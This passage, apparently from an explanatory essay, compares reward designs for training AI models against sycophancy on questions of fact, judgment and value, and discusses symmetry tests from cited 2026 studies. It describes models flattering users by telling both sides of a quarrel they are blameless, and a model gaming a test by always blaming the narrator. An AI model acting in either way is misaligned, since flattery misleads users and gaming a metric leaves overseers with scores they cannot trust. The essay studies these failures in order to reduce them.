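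| Reward | Fact | Judgment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holding and updating** | Strong if the examples are balanced | Usable if experts agree on what should change the answer | Poor, as there is no correct answer to hold |
| **The user's accuracy** | Strongest, with a penalty for false claims | Good for forecasts, but slow | Limited to the facts involved |
| **Symmetry** | A useful check that misses consistent errors | Good | Good, but vague answers pass |
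| **Process** | A supplement | Good if the grader tests results | Probably the best available |

On questions of fact, rewarding the user's accuracy should come first because accuracy is the purpose of the conversation. This reward also discourages reflexive contradiction without a separate rule, since the assistant loses reward when it talks a user out of a true belief. It penalises point-scoring only if that gets in the way of learning, as it did for the students in the diffusion experiment. The paired reward is cheaper and needs no users, so developers would probably use it for most of the training and measure users' beliefs in a smaller number of conversations.

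For questions of judgment, developers can reward the assistant for revising its advice when new information warrants it, regardless of how the user's decision turns out. Shapira and colleagues judge changed answers in much the same way. Advice about the start-up should change if the user mentions a sick parent who depends on the salary, but not if the user only sounds more enthusiastic. Developers can check this with a symmetry test, in which an eager user and a reluctant one give the assistant the same facts.

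Value questions are harder because a model can change its answer without making a mistake. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studies moral dilemmas in which each option is defensible. It argues against counting every departure from a model's first answer as giving in, and examines when models yield and when they resist. An assistant may reasonably give more weight to loyalty after a user explains what a friendship has meant to her.

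It is less reasonable to tell both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test that presents the same conflict from each side and counts a model as sycophantic if it finds the narrator blameless both times. Yang and colleagues also used this measure. The test is good if the model has to choose one party, but in some real quarrels nobody is to blame, and the model should be free to say so to both. A developer also needs to count how often the model blames the narrator both times. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always blaming the narrator.
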